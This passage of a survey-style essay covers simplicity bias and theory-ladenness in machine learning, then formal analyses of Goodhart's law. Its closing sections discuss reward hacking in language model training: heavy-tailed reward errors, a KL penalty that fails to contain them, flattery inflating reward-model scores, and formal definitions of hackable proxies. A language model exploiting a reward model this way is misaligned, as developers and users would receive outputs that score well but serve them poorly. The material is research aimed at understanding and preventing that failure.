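This is probably the best available answer to the problem of language dependence, since it replaces an arbitrary choice with a fact about the predictor's situation. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that the predictions will be right. They claim only that no realistic alternative will do much better, and Schurz makes the same kind of claim for meta-induction. Like the original, M^q cannot be computed, so Neth's dilemma still applies to anything that approximates it.

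### Do neural networks favour simple functions?

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real data and neural networks are both biased towards low complexity. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity, but compressing a dataset gives an upper limit on it. They found that networks designed for images could compress the labels of datasets from unrelated domains, which would be impossible if those labels were typical of all possible labellings. They also found that language models, even with random parameters, give more probability to simple sequences than to complex ones, so training cannot be the whole explanation.

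In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) changed how they set a network's initial parameters to strengthen or weaken its tendency, before training, to compute simple functions. With structured targets, the networks generalised well when that tendency was strong enough to offset the vastly greater number of complex functions. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that gives some theoretical explanation for such a tendency. It shows that, in wide networks, an unusually large share of parameter settings compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute. They add that nobody yet knows whether this extends to a preference for short programs in general.

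*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) makes the stronger claim that language models can be treated as practical versions of Solomonoff's method. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) replies that any good general predictor exploits visible statistical regularities, so its success is compatible with Solomonoff-like induction but is weak evidence for it. A network's architecture and its way of representing data also amount to an implicit choice of description language.

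Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) support that last point in *Neural Redshift*. They examined networks with random parameters and found that the preference for simple functions came from particular components, such as the common ReLU activation function (which replaces negative numbers with zero). Other components produced networks that favoured more complex functions. Simplicity bias is therefore a property of the designs engineers have settled on, which they chose partly because they worked. Ebtekar and colleagues make a similar objection to Goldblum's argument. They argue that the no-free-lunch theorem for series of problems applies to an appeal to past success, and that "low complexity" still needs a reference point.

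### What learning theory says about Occam's razor

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains how a network with a huge hypothesis class can avoid overfitting. It needs a soft preference, which leaves every function available but favours the simpler ones among those that fit. One can fit a polynomial of very high degree, for instance, and penalise the higher powers more heavily. The mathematics behind this is an old bound. Give each function h a prior weight P(h) before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ over n independent examples, every h satisfies

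true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

If P(h) is 2^(−length in bits), a 100-bit rule that fits 1,000 examples perfectly has a true error of at most 19% with 95% confidence. With 100,000 examples, the bound is below 2%.

The bound holds for any prior weights fixed in advance, including weights that favour long programs, so it doesn't prove that simpler rules are more likely to be true. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, quotes Judea Pearl's 1978 observation that the guarantees would be identical for any collection with the same number of hypotheses.

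Sterkenburg argues that the simplicity that matters in learning theory is that of the hypothesis class, rather than of any single hypothesis. A standard measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to this dimension. The measure can differ sharply from ordinary ideas of simplicity. For example, the sine curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but their class has infinite dimension because varying α can produce every labelling of arbitrarily large sets of points.

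He concludes that people who want a strong guarantee should express what they already know in the smallest class their knowledge justifies. A class with one member would have a perfect guarantee but leave nothing to learn. This argument justifies a kind of simplicity without assuming that the world is simple, but it gives no reason to think that the shorter of two rules that fit the data is the one the designers want.

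### When the simpler rule is the wrong one

Suppose the X-ray films from Hospitals A and B are correctly labelled, and that a program to detect the scanner mark takes 100 bits while a program to detect a lesion takes 10,000. Both programs predict every label correctly. The Solomonoff prior gives the mark program 2^9,900 times the weight of the lesion program, and more films from the same two hospitals do not change that ratio. With 100,000 films, the bound above limits the mark program's error to about 2% and the lesion program's error to about 19%. The mathematics is correct, because the mark does predict the labels perfectly at those hospitals.

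Scorzato's test does not rule out the mark, which is easier to measure directly than a lesion. Background information helps more, because if q contains a working lesion detector, the lesion rule needs only a short command. But the mark rule is also short, and comparing the rules' lengths does not take into account that the disease is in the lungs.

Simplicity can also favour the intended rule. The films from Hospital C fit "lesion" and "lesion and mark" equally well, and "lesion", the intended rule, is the shorter program. A preference for short programs helps when the unwanted rule is the intended rule with something added, but does harm when the unwanted rule is a simpler substitute.

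If the labels came from radiologists' reports, the problem is worse, and a better language cannot fix it. The function that is right about every patient disagrees with 70 of the 1,000 labels. Even a predictor that combined this function with exact knowledge of how often reports err would lose about 360 bits over all 1,000 labels, while the lesion rule would lose none. If the choice of language gave the correct function an initial advantage of 10,000 bits, fewer than 30,000 films would eliminate it. Solomonoff's guarantee ensures this outcome because it is a guarantee of good predictions of the labels.

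*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), by Harshay Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, reports the classic experiment on networks that learn simple substitutes for their intended targets. The researchers placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. In training, every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck, so either half gave the answer. Shuffling the photographs afterwards hardly changed the networks' accuracy, but shuffling the digits reduced it to about chance. The networks relied on the digit alone, even though a network could have learned to use both halves. Combining several separately trained networks did not fix this, because they all shared the bias.

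Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) later found, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, that networks that relied on a misleading feature had often learned the intended one too. Retraining only the final layer, on a small set of examples in which the misleading feature no longer predicted the label, was enough to make the network rely more on the intended feature. To assemble those examples, someone still had to know which feature was misleading.

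### Do large models converge?

A more optimistic view is that learning easy substitutes for the intended target is a problem of small models and narrow tasks. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks grow and train on more varied data, their internal representations become more alike. A representation here is the list of numbers that a network computes from an input on the way to its answer. Two networks have similar representations if they place the same inputs close together, and the paper reports that larger and more capable language models have representations more similar to those of vision models. It proposes that all these networks are approaching a shared statistical model of the reality that produced the data. One reason it gives is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple functions, since many functions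 may fit the data but few of them are simple.

If this were right, it would weaken the worry about underdetermination, since accidents of training would matter less and less. But in the original measurements, the best scores between language and vision models were only around 0.16, on a scale where 1 means that every input has the same nearest neighbours in both models. The paper leaves open how to interpret these scores.

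Later tests have produced mixed evidence. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, learned to translate one text model's representations into another's without examples of the same text represented in both. This would be hard to explain if the two had little structure in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common measures of similarity rise with network size even when there is no real agreement. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained, including between vision and language.

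Even complete convergence would leave the X-ray problem unsolved. Scanner marks are real and predictive, so a good enough model of reality would represent them alongside lesions. Two networks with identical representations of every film could still disagree about 160 patients at Hospital C, because one bases its diagnosis on the lesion and the other on the mark.

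## Where does theory enter a machine learning project?

Telling a lesion from a scanner mark takes some knowledge of lungs and scanners. One popular view is that nobody has to supply such knowledge if there is enough data. In his 2008 essay *The End of Theory*, Chris Anderson, then editor-in-chief of *Wired*, wrote that "with enough data, the numbers speak for themselves." He claimed that massive datasets were making the scientific method obsolete, because correlations would be enough and scientists would no longer need to form a hypothesis, build a model and test it.

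Boon (2020), in *How scientists are brought back into science*, considers what this would have meant for physics. If Boyle and Gay-Lussac had fed their measurements of a gas's pressure, volume and temperature into a learning machine, it would have returned a function that predicts new measurements. Nobody would have needed the gas laws, or even the idea of a gas molecule. But the example also suggests a flaw in Anderson's claim. Before the machine could receive any data, somebody had to decide that those three quantities mattered, build instruments to measure them and seal the vessel so that no gas escaped.

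### The theory-free ideal

Most scientists would not go as far as Anderson, but weaker versions of his view are common. In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) uses "theory-free ideal" for the belief that science should minimise or even eliminate theoretical input. One of Andrews's examples is a 2019 publication by the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute. It describes the standard use of machine learning in science as searching a large dataset for patterns without considering where the data came from or what scientists already know about the system.

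Some philosophers accept a similar picture. Andrews quotes Srećković, Berber and Filipović (2022), who think that statisticians build their models on theoretical assumptions about the target while machine learning practitioners build theirs from data, and that machine learning therefore predicts without explaining. Boge (2022) contrasts deep learning, which starts from a conception of the data, with computer simulation, which starts from a conception of the thing under study. Srećković et al. and Boge all expect this difference to change science profoundly.

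Boon agrees that nobody needs to feed a theory or a law into the learning process, but she draws the opposite conclusion, that machine learning cannot replace science, because people need knowledge they can understand to ask good questions and design interventions. But her footnotes make the shared premise look weaker. She grants there that current algorithms depend to varying degrees on background knowledge, and that a programmer who fits a straight line to past car prices has already confined the search to straight lines.

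Andrews uses "theory" to mean any knowledge of the subject or way of conceptualising it, and argues that every inference people draw with machine learning needs theory, whether or not anyone states it. This is because machine learning is induction, and induction always needs something besides the observations. Even counting three experiences as three instances of the same thing requires a concept of that thing. Andrews cites the no-free-lunch theorems in support.

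Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, adds that even objective Bayesians, who hold one of the strictest traditional views of evidence, need both evidence and a rule for updating their beliefs.

The argument is sound, but its conclusion is weaker than it looks, because a preference for short programs is also "something besides the observations", and a learner could have that preference without containing any facts about lungs. Andrews has to rely on a more specific account of induction and on case studies to show that projects need knowledge of their subject.

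### Norton's local facts

The account comes from John Norton, whose reply to the grue problem also rested on facts about particular kinds of thing. In *A Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2003) argues that induction has no universal rules. Philosophers had hoped to find some because deduction has them. For example, "All A are B, this is an A, so this is a B" is valid whatever A and B are.

Norton compares two inductions that share a form. Some samples of bismuth melt at a certain temperature, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at a certain temperature, so all samples of wax do. The first inference is good because chemistry has established that samples of an element, such as bismuth, generally have the same melting point. The second is bad because nothing similar holds for wax, a name that covers many different mixtures.

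If a particular fact justifies an inference, people can reduce the risk of error by investigating that fact, and they can draw more inferences as they learn more facts. For example, a team that wants to use its X-ray software at a new hospital can ask which fact would make that safe and check whether it holds there.

*Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* reports that critics can best challenge Norton with cases where people seem to reason well without knowing any relevant local facts. The essay defends him against one such case. Machine learning appears to supply many more, because engineers often build accurate models in fields they know little about. One possible reply is that a model can succeed because the fact that licenses its inferences holds, even if nobody on the team knows it. The team would then have a working model but little basis for predicting when it will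 stop working.

### Five places where people add theory

Andrews finds theory at five points in a project: problem formulation, data collection and curation, model design, training, and evaluation. The X-ray software can illustrate all of them.

To formulate the problem, the team has to decide whether to predict pneumonia or any abnormality, and whether a film alone contains enough information to do so. It then has to choose hospitals, discard unusable films and settle on a source of labels. Database curators may do some of this work before the project starts. *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* (Termine, Ratti and Facchini, 2024) cites Sabina Leonelli's research on biological databases, whose curators classify data using biologists' terms for the phenomena they study. Anyone who trains a model on such a database adopts that classification.

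Designing a model includes choosing which functions the network can easily represent, and training it includes choosing a loss function. Suppose that nine out of ten similar patients will cost a hospital $1,000 next year and the tenth will cost $91,000. A model trained to minimise the average absolute error will predict the median, $1,000, for each of them, while one trained to minimise the average squared error will predict the mean, $10,000. No amount of data can determine which prediction is better, because that depends on whether the hospital wants to know about a typical patient or plan its budget.

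Finally, evaluation requires a standard to compare the model against. For the X-ray software, the team has to decide whether that standard is the radiologist's report, a second reading by experts or a later diagnosis.

### AlphaFold 2

Andrews's example of theory used well is AlphaFold 2, a system from Google DeepMind that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain built from twenty kinds of amino acids. The chain folds, and its shape determines what the protein does. Biologists can work out the order of the amino acids from DNA fairly easily, but predicting the fold is much harder because amino acids far apart in the chain can attract or repel one another.

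The system's input already contains a lot of biology. Besides the protein's own sequence, it includes the known structures of a few similar proteins and a multiple sequence alignment, which lines the sequence up with related ones from other organisms. Some positions far apart in the chain tend to change together across the aligned sequences. This suggests that they touch in the folded protein, since a change at one could spoil the fit unless the other changed too. The alignment is evidence about shape only if something like this is true of evolution.

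The team designed the network around their view of a protein as a graph in space that links nearby residues (the amino acids in the chain). The network therefore works with two tables, one for the alignment and one with an entry for every pair of residues. A series of 48 blocks refines both tables and passes information between them. Another module converts the results into positions for the atoms, and the network feeds its prediction back through the process three times.

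The loss function is just as specialised. It gives substantial weight to whether each residue faces the right way, and during fine-tuning it penalises shapes that violate the known geometry of bonds between amino acids. The team then evaluated the system at CASP14, a competition that compares predictions with structures found by experiment.

AlphaFold 2 shows that a team can build in a great deal of theory and succeed, but not that all of the theory was necessary. Abramson, Adler and colleagues described its successor in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (2024). The new system does less processing of alignments, produces atom positions more directly and drops the penalties for impossible bond geometry. It also covers many more kinds of molecule. However, the simplification means that it sometimes gives molecules the wrong handedness or makes atoms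 overlap.

### Plots of single cells

Andrews's example of ignored theory comes from single-cell transcriptomics, which measures how active each gene is in each of thousands or even millions of cells. These data have thousands of dimensions, too many to plot directly, so researchers usually reduce them in two steps. Principal component analysis (PCA) first reduces each cell's data to a few dozen numbers, then either t-SNE or UMAP places each cell as a dot on a flat plot. The dots form clusters, which researchers interpret as types of cell or stages of development. *TopoMetry systematically learns and evaluates the latent geometry of single-cell data* describes PCA followed by UMAP as the de facto standard. According to Andrews, people favour such methods because they seem to be driven by the data, with little human input.

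Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after the reduction to test how much of the original data survives. They used Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. The average distance was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, two sets of 30 neighbours share about 14 members.

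They also tried cases where they knew the right answer. They rolled a flat sheet into a spiral, known as a Swiss roll, and used UMAP to flatten it again. None of the resulting plots recovered the sheet, and at some settings it broke up into separate islands. When they placed evenly scattered random points on a plot fitted to real cells, the points took on a structure like that of the cells. (Andrews describes the test on a known shape as a replication of the whole workflow, but the Swiss roll went through UMAP alone.)

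In data from real cells, changing the number of neighbours that UMAP considers could make a population seem present in one experimental condition and absent from another. In their supplement, Chari and Pachter note that researchers often use prior knowledge to tune such settings, which conflicts with the aim of an "unsupervised" picture of the data.

Their most famous demonstration was a network that arranged cells in the shape of an elephant. By their measures of distance between and within cell types, the elephant was about as faithful to the data as t-SNE or UMAP. In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced this result but rejected the conclusion that the usual plots are arbitrary. Biologists often care less about distances than about which cells belong together. When Lause and colleagues predicted each cell's type from its ten nearest neighbours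 on the plot, they were right more than 90% of the time with t-SNE and UMAP, but less than 62% of the time with the elephant or with PCA alone. The original labels came from clustering, which might have favoured some plots, so they also tested simulated cells of known type and found the same result. They agree that the plots distort distances and that nobody should use them for further calculations, but they recommend them for forming hypotheses.

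This reply weakens Andrews's case against the plots, because they clearly carry biological information. But it supports the more general point, since both groups had to decide what a good plot should preserve before they could score one, and they could not derive that decision from measurements of gene activity.

The two case studies cannot show that explicit theory explains why some projects succeed and others fail, because the cases also differ in other ways. AlphaFold 2 had known protein structures to learn from and a public test of its predictions, while exploratory plots usually have neither.

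### Can engineers ignore the subject?

Termine and colleagues think that both sides of this debate oversimplify. They use "theory" to mean the knowledge of a particular scientific field, and ask whether a given task requires it. For contrast, they use the SIR model of epidemics, which divides a population into people who are susceptible, infected or removed. The model includes no way for infected people to become susceptible again, because its makers assume that infection leads to immunity. That assumption comes from immunology, and nobody could write the equations without some assumption of this kind.

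With neural networks, by contrast, engineers can use the same loss function to predict cancer risk or an investor's income. They can use a recurrent network (one designed for sequences) on brain signals or energy prices, and a convolutional network on photographs of cats or melanomas. Termine and colleagues call such tasks "theory-indifferent", meaning that people can draw on knowledge of the field but do not have to. They cite AlphaFold as a case where people did.

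They also see a trend in this direction. Researchers who used brain scans to detect psychiatric disorders once selected features such as cortical thickness, because neuroscience suggested they were relevant. Deep networks can instead learn features from the pixels.

Termine and colleagues do not claim that the finished model is free of theory. They use "theory-infection" for cases where a curator's classifications pass into a model through the data, even though nobody consults them during training. They use "theory-aid" for the knowledge of their field that scientists need to interpret and use a model. For example, in 2011 Capriotti and Altman trained a classifier to recognise cancer-causing mutations, then checked its results against a standard catalogue of biological processes. The mutations it linked to cancer tended to occur in genes associated with processes such as growth, which made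 sense to biologists.

Much of the disagreement with Andrews is therefore about what "theory" means. If it includes any way of conceptualising the subject, theory enters every project, but if it means a field's specialised knowledge, engineers can often build an accurate model without it. Both papers agree that field knowledge shapes the data and matters when people use the results.

Whether model design depends on theory is still disputed. Termine and colleagues treat a method's success in many fields as evidence that it does not depend on theory. But a method used in many fields may carry the same assumption into each of them. A convolutional layer applies the same filter at each position in an image, which suits cases where a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. That is reasonable for recognizing cats, but on a chest film a bright patch means one thing in the lung and another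 in the corner of the image. Later layers can take position into account, but the filter itself cannot distinguish the two. In this sense, a design that requires no medical knowledge can still embody background theory about medical images.

### The bitter lesson and language models

The computer scientist Richard Sutton gives a reason to favor methods that don't depend on a theory of the problem. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten systems that contain their designers' understanding of a problem. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He recommends building in methods that can discover structure, rather than the structure people have already discovered.

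Sutton's argument is about which assumptions are useful, and it does not imply that a learner can do without any. He notes that modern vision systems still use convolution and certain kinds of invariance, such as giving the same answer when an object moves across the image. The move from AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3 fits his account fairly well, since AlphaFold 3 contains less hand-built geometry but still uses evolutionary data.

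General language models are a harder case for Andrews because their initial training has a single objective, predicting the next piece of text, whatever the subject. Termine and colleagues say that people build these models in a completely theory-independent way, but their own concept of theory-infection suggests that this claim needs qualifying. The training text comes from people who had already divided the world into elements, diseases and crimes, so a model can pick up the concepts of chemistry even if none of its engineers knows any chemistry. The developers also decide which text to include and, in later training, which answers to reward.

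The objective rewards accurate predictions of what people wrote, whether or not it was true, so anyone who relies on the resulting model for facts is assuming that true statements are common enough in the text, or that later training has compensated if they are not. These assumptions are harder to examine than AlphaFold 2's, because a chemist can inspect a penalty for impossible bonds, but nobody has a list of the assumptions contained in trillions of words.

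### A label is a theory of the target

Even a team that builds no knowledge of its subject into a model has to choose what the model will predict. If it trains the model on billing codes for stroke, for instance, it assumes that the codes show who had a stroke. That depends on how patients, doctors and insurers behave, so the assumption can be false even when every code is recorded correctly.

Social scientists have long studied how to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, poverty or the need for health care. They call these things constructs. Researchers infer a construct from things they can observe, and the assumptions that connect the two make up a measurement model. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) applies this approach to machine learning. A measure has construct validity if it captures the intended construct, and it is reliable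 if repeated measurements give similar results. A measure can be reliable without being valid, as with a bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high.

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into several parts. The table below applies some of them to the use of a patient's medical costs as a measure of how much care the patient needs.

| Aspect of validity | What it requires | Medical costs as a measure of need |
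| --- | --- | --- |
| Face | The measure looks plausible | Sicker people usually cost more |
| Content | It covers the whole construct | Untreated illness may cost nothing |
| Convergent | It agrees with other measures of the construct | Researchers can compare costs with diagnoses and blood tests |
| Discriminant | It does not vary with unrelated things | Costs also depend on insurance and access to doctors |
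| Consequential | Using it has acceptable effects | People with poor access to care may receive even less |

### Health costs and health needs

American hospitals have used this measure on a large scale. Many run programmes that give extra attention to patients with complex needs, and choose the patients with commercial software. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used example at a large academic hospital. The software gave each patient a risk score by predicting their future medical costs. The hospital automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

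The researchers had records for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. The records included each patient's score, later costs and later health, so the researchers could compare the health of Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that Black patients were sicker, so differences in how doctors recorded diagnoses could not fully explain the gap.

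The software did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so it met its specified objective. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost about $1,801 less per year than white patients. The researchers attribute this largely to unequal access to care and to differences in how the health system treats Black patients. Costs therefore understated Black patients' needs, and a more accurate prediction of costs would have understated them too.

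To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a rule that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. Under this rule, the Black share of patients identified automatically by the hospital rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained new models on the same inputs with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The software's manufacturer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients nationwide and found a similar bias. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predictions of health and cost. This reduced the excess of chronic illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84%.

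Choosing that label required knowledge of how people come to incur medical costs, which the cost figures alone could not provide. The new label rests on assumptions too. Hospitals want to enrol the patients who would benefit most from extra care, and these may not be the patients with the most chronic conditions. Someone with six conditions may already be receiving all the care that would help, while someone with two may be about to have a crisis that a phone call from a nurse could prevent.

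## What happens when an imperfect objective is optimised hard?

The hospital in the last example enrolled patients from the top of a list ranked by predicted cost. This is mild optimisation compared with training, but a proxy that tracks its target well across a whole list can still track it badly among the few highest scores. Several groups have tried to formalise Goodhart's law mathematically to predict when harder optimisation stops helping and when it starts to do harm.

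### Four ways to break a proxy

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. They imagine a regulator who cannot observe the goal directly and so accepts only states of the world in which a proxy exceeds a threshold. The table gives an example of each mechanism and the knowledge that would have prevented the failure. The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), and the others are Manheim and Garrabrant's.

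| Variant | What goes wrong | Example | Missing background theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors | A coach picks basketball players by height alone | How much of the proxy's variation is error |
| Extremal | Extreme scores occur under unfamiliar conditions | An engineer trusts a wind gauge in a storm beyond its design limits | Where the known relationship ends |
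| Causal | Somebody's intervention changes the relationship | A teacher raises pupils' recorded grades | What causes what |
| Adversarial | Other people respond to the measure | A government pays for dead cobras, so people breed them | What other people want and can do |

(Manheim and Garrabrant note that the cobra story may not be true.)

Extremal failures can occur without chance errors or an adversary. Suppose the goal is x − x³/1000, and engineers who have only seen values of x between 0 and 5 use x itself as the proxy. In that range, the proxy differs from the goal by at most 0.125. But the goal peaks at about 12, when x is about 18, and falls to −24 by x = 40, while the proxy keeps rising. More observations below 5 would help only if they were precise enough to reveal the cubic term. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a common version of this in machine learning, where people fit a low-degree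 polynomial because the higher-degree terms are small in the region they have observed.

### How much of a high score is luck?

The regressional case is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a company tests job applicants, and each score is the applicant's true ability plus an independent error. Ability and error both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If an applicant scores 4, ability and error each account for half of the score on average, because they have the same distribution. The applicant's expected ability is therefore 2.

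Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. When the true value X and the error Z are independent and normal with mean zero, the expected true value at a score of s is

s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the error had a variance of 3 instead of 1, a score of 4 would imply an expected ability of 1.

The company will be disappointed by its highest-scoring applicants, but it was right to prefer them, because an applicant who scores 4 has a higher expected ability than one who scores 3. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the correction. The correction lowers the company's expectations, but it changes whom the company hires only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, a score of 4 with an error variance of 3 implies an expected ability of 1, while a score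 of 3 with an error variance of 1 implies 1.5.

### The shape of the error's tail

These reassuring results depend on the errors being normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Many quantities, such as financial returns, take extreme values much more often. Suppose ability is still standard normal and independent of the error, but the error follows a power law, exceeding x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1. The table compares the expected ability of applicants who pass various thresholds.

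| Score above | Expected ability with normal errors | Expected ability with power-law errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

A stricter threshold always selects better applicants when the errors are normally distributed, but when the errors follow a power law, a strict enough threshold selects applicants who are barely better than average.

To score above 100, an applicant of ability 2 needs an error above 98, and an applicant of ability −2 needs an error above 102. Under the power law, these errors are almost equally likely, so the better applicant is only about 13% more likely to pass. If the errors were normally distributed, the better applicant would be more than 10¹⁷ times as likely to pass, even at a threshold of 10.

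Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They assume that:

- the true value V and the error X are independent;
- V has a finite mean;
- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed, which means that when the sum of two draws is very large, one of them is usually responsible for nearly all of it;
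- the tail of V is thinner than that of X by somewhat more than a factor of the threshold t.

Under these assumptions, the expected value of V among outcomes with X + V above t returns to its ordinary average as t grows, so extreme selection gains nothing. They also prove a converse. If X and V are independent, V has a finite mean and no upper limit, and the chance that the error X exceeds x shrinks faster than any exponential, then the expected value of V among the selected outcomes grows without limit as t grows.

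However, if luck is independent of ability, selecting on the score cannot leave the company with people who are worse on average than a random sample of applicants. More able applicants need less luck to reach any given threshold, so they are at least as likely to pass as less able ones.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) instead ask how well the measure and the goal correlate among the top fraction of scores. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation falls to zero and strong if it becomes negative. Most of their results also assume an independent error.

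When the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, an exponentially distributed error gives a weak effect. If that error averages 0.05, selection raises the expected goal to about 0.95, and stronger selection doesn't raise it further. A power-law error gives a strong effect, in which the expected goal rises at first, then falls back towards 0.5, its value without selection. When the goal and the error both follow power laws, the outcome depends on which has the heavier tail. If the goal does, the correlation among the top scores approaches 1.

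People can therefore learn little from the ordinary correlation between a measure and its goal about how hard they can safely optimise the measure. Suppose the correlation is 0.99. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's approximation implies that people can select roughly the top one in 50 billion before the measure loses most of its value as a guide. If the error instead follows a power law and the goal is bounded, their rough rule is that selecting a group smaller than the top 14% can be counterproductive.

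### Does staying close to the original model help?

Developers of language models use a safeguard meant to prevent this sort of failure. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. They then train the language model to maximise the reward model's score minus a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the language model's distribution of outputs has moved from where it started. For distributions P and Q, the KL divergence is the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outputs x.

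Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail when the reward is heavy-tailed. With the power-law error from the table, suppose the model changes so that 1% of its outputs have errors above 1,000, up from one in a billion. The average error rises by about 15, but the KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.15. If instead one output in 100,000 has an error above a million, the average rises by the same amount and the divergence is only about 0.0003. A model can therefore have an enormous average reward while being almost identical to the original and no more useful. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value is light-tailed with no upper limit, the penalty works as intended, and gradually relaxing it raises the true value without limit.

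They then tested two open reward models by scoring 30,000 random strings of tokens (the pieces of text that language models process) and 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model, and by searching for strings with unusually high rewards. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, though one plot of rewards for random strings was ambiguous. The strings they found by searching were so improbable that using the best one 1% of the time would have meant a KL divergence of about 13 for a gain of a few hundredths in reward. These results are mild evidence against heavy-tailed errors in those two models, but they can't rule out such errors because the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

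### When the error depends on the true value

A test's errors may be roughly independent of ability, but a reward model's errors probably depend on the quality of the answers. For instance, flattering the reader makes an answer worse but may raise its score.

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the independence assumption in two settings. In the first, the goal and the discrepancy are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. If a is greater than b, the expected goal among scores above a high threshold m is approximately

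m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

This grows with m, so optimisation keeps helping. The condition on the variances guarantees that a + c is positive, which means the measure and the goal were positively correlated before selection. The correlation still falls to zero within the selected group, but they call this "benign" Goodhart because the goal keeps improving.

The results are much worse in their second setting, where the goal is never negative and averages 1, and large discrepancies tend to accompany low values of the goal. High scores then come mostly from nearly worthless outcomes. Suppose the discrepancy exceeds x with probability 1/x². Among outcomes that score above 100, the expected value of the goal is about 1/10,000. If the probability is instead 1/x³, which gives a thinner tail, the expected value falls to about 1/1,000,000. So a thinner tail can make the result worse when the discrepancy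 depends on the goal.

Majka and El-Mhamdi use "strong" only for cases like this, in which the goal falls to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use it for any negative correlation among the top scores. By the stricter definition, Kwa and colleagues' theorem about independent heavy-tailed errors describes only a weak effect, because the true value returns to its average.

Even normal errors can block progress if they occur in the wrong places. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value is standard normal, and the proxy is exact except when the true value lies between −1 and 1. In that range the proxy has a normal error with a wider spread than the true value. Almost every extremely high score then belongs to a mediocre outcome with a large error, so the expected true value never rises much above 1, however strict the threshold. (They give the limit as 0, but the better outcomes within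 that range need less luck to pass, so it should be 1.)

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct the most extreme case. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the goal, so a routine check of those two statistics would not reveal a problem. But the error's tail is heavier where the goal's value is lower, and as selection gets stricter, the goal's expected value falls without limit.

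El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose suggestions change what its user asks for. The designers know the user's underlying taste but underestimate how quickly exposure shifts the user's stated preferences. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the designers' measure correlates at 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. The version that maximises the measure scores 61,099 on it but only 986 on actual satisfaction, while the best available version would have scored 56,539 on satisfaction. They say that such a simple model is not compelling evidence about real systems. It does illustrate how testing on a fixed dataset can miss an algorithm's effect on its users.

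### Is any proxy safe to optimise?

These results all use probability distributions to describe which outcomes a search will find. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask the more cautious question of whether a search could go wrong at all. They call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward, and "unhackable" otherwise. Whether a pair is hackable depends on which policies are available.

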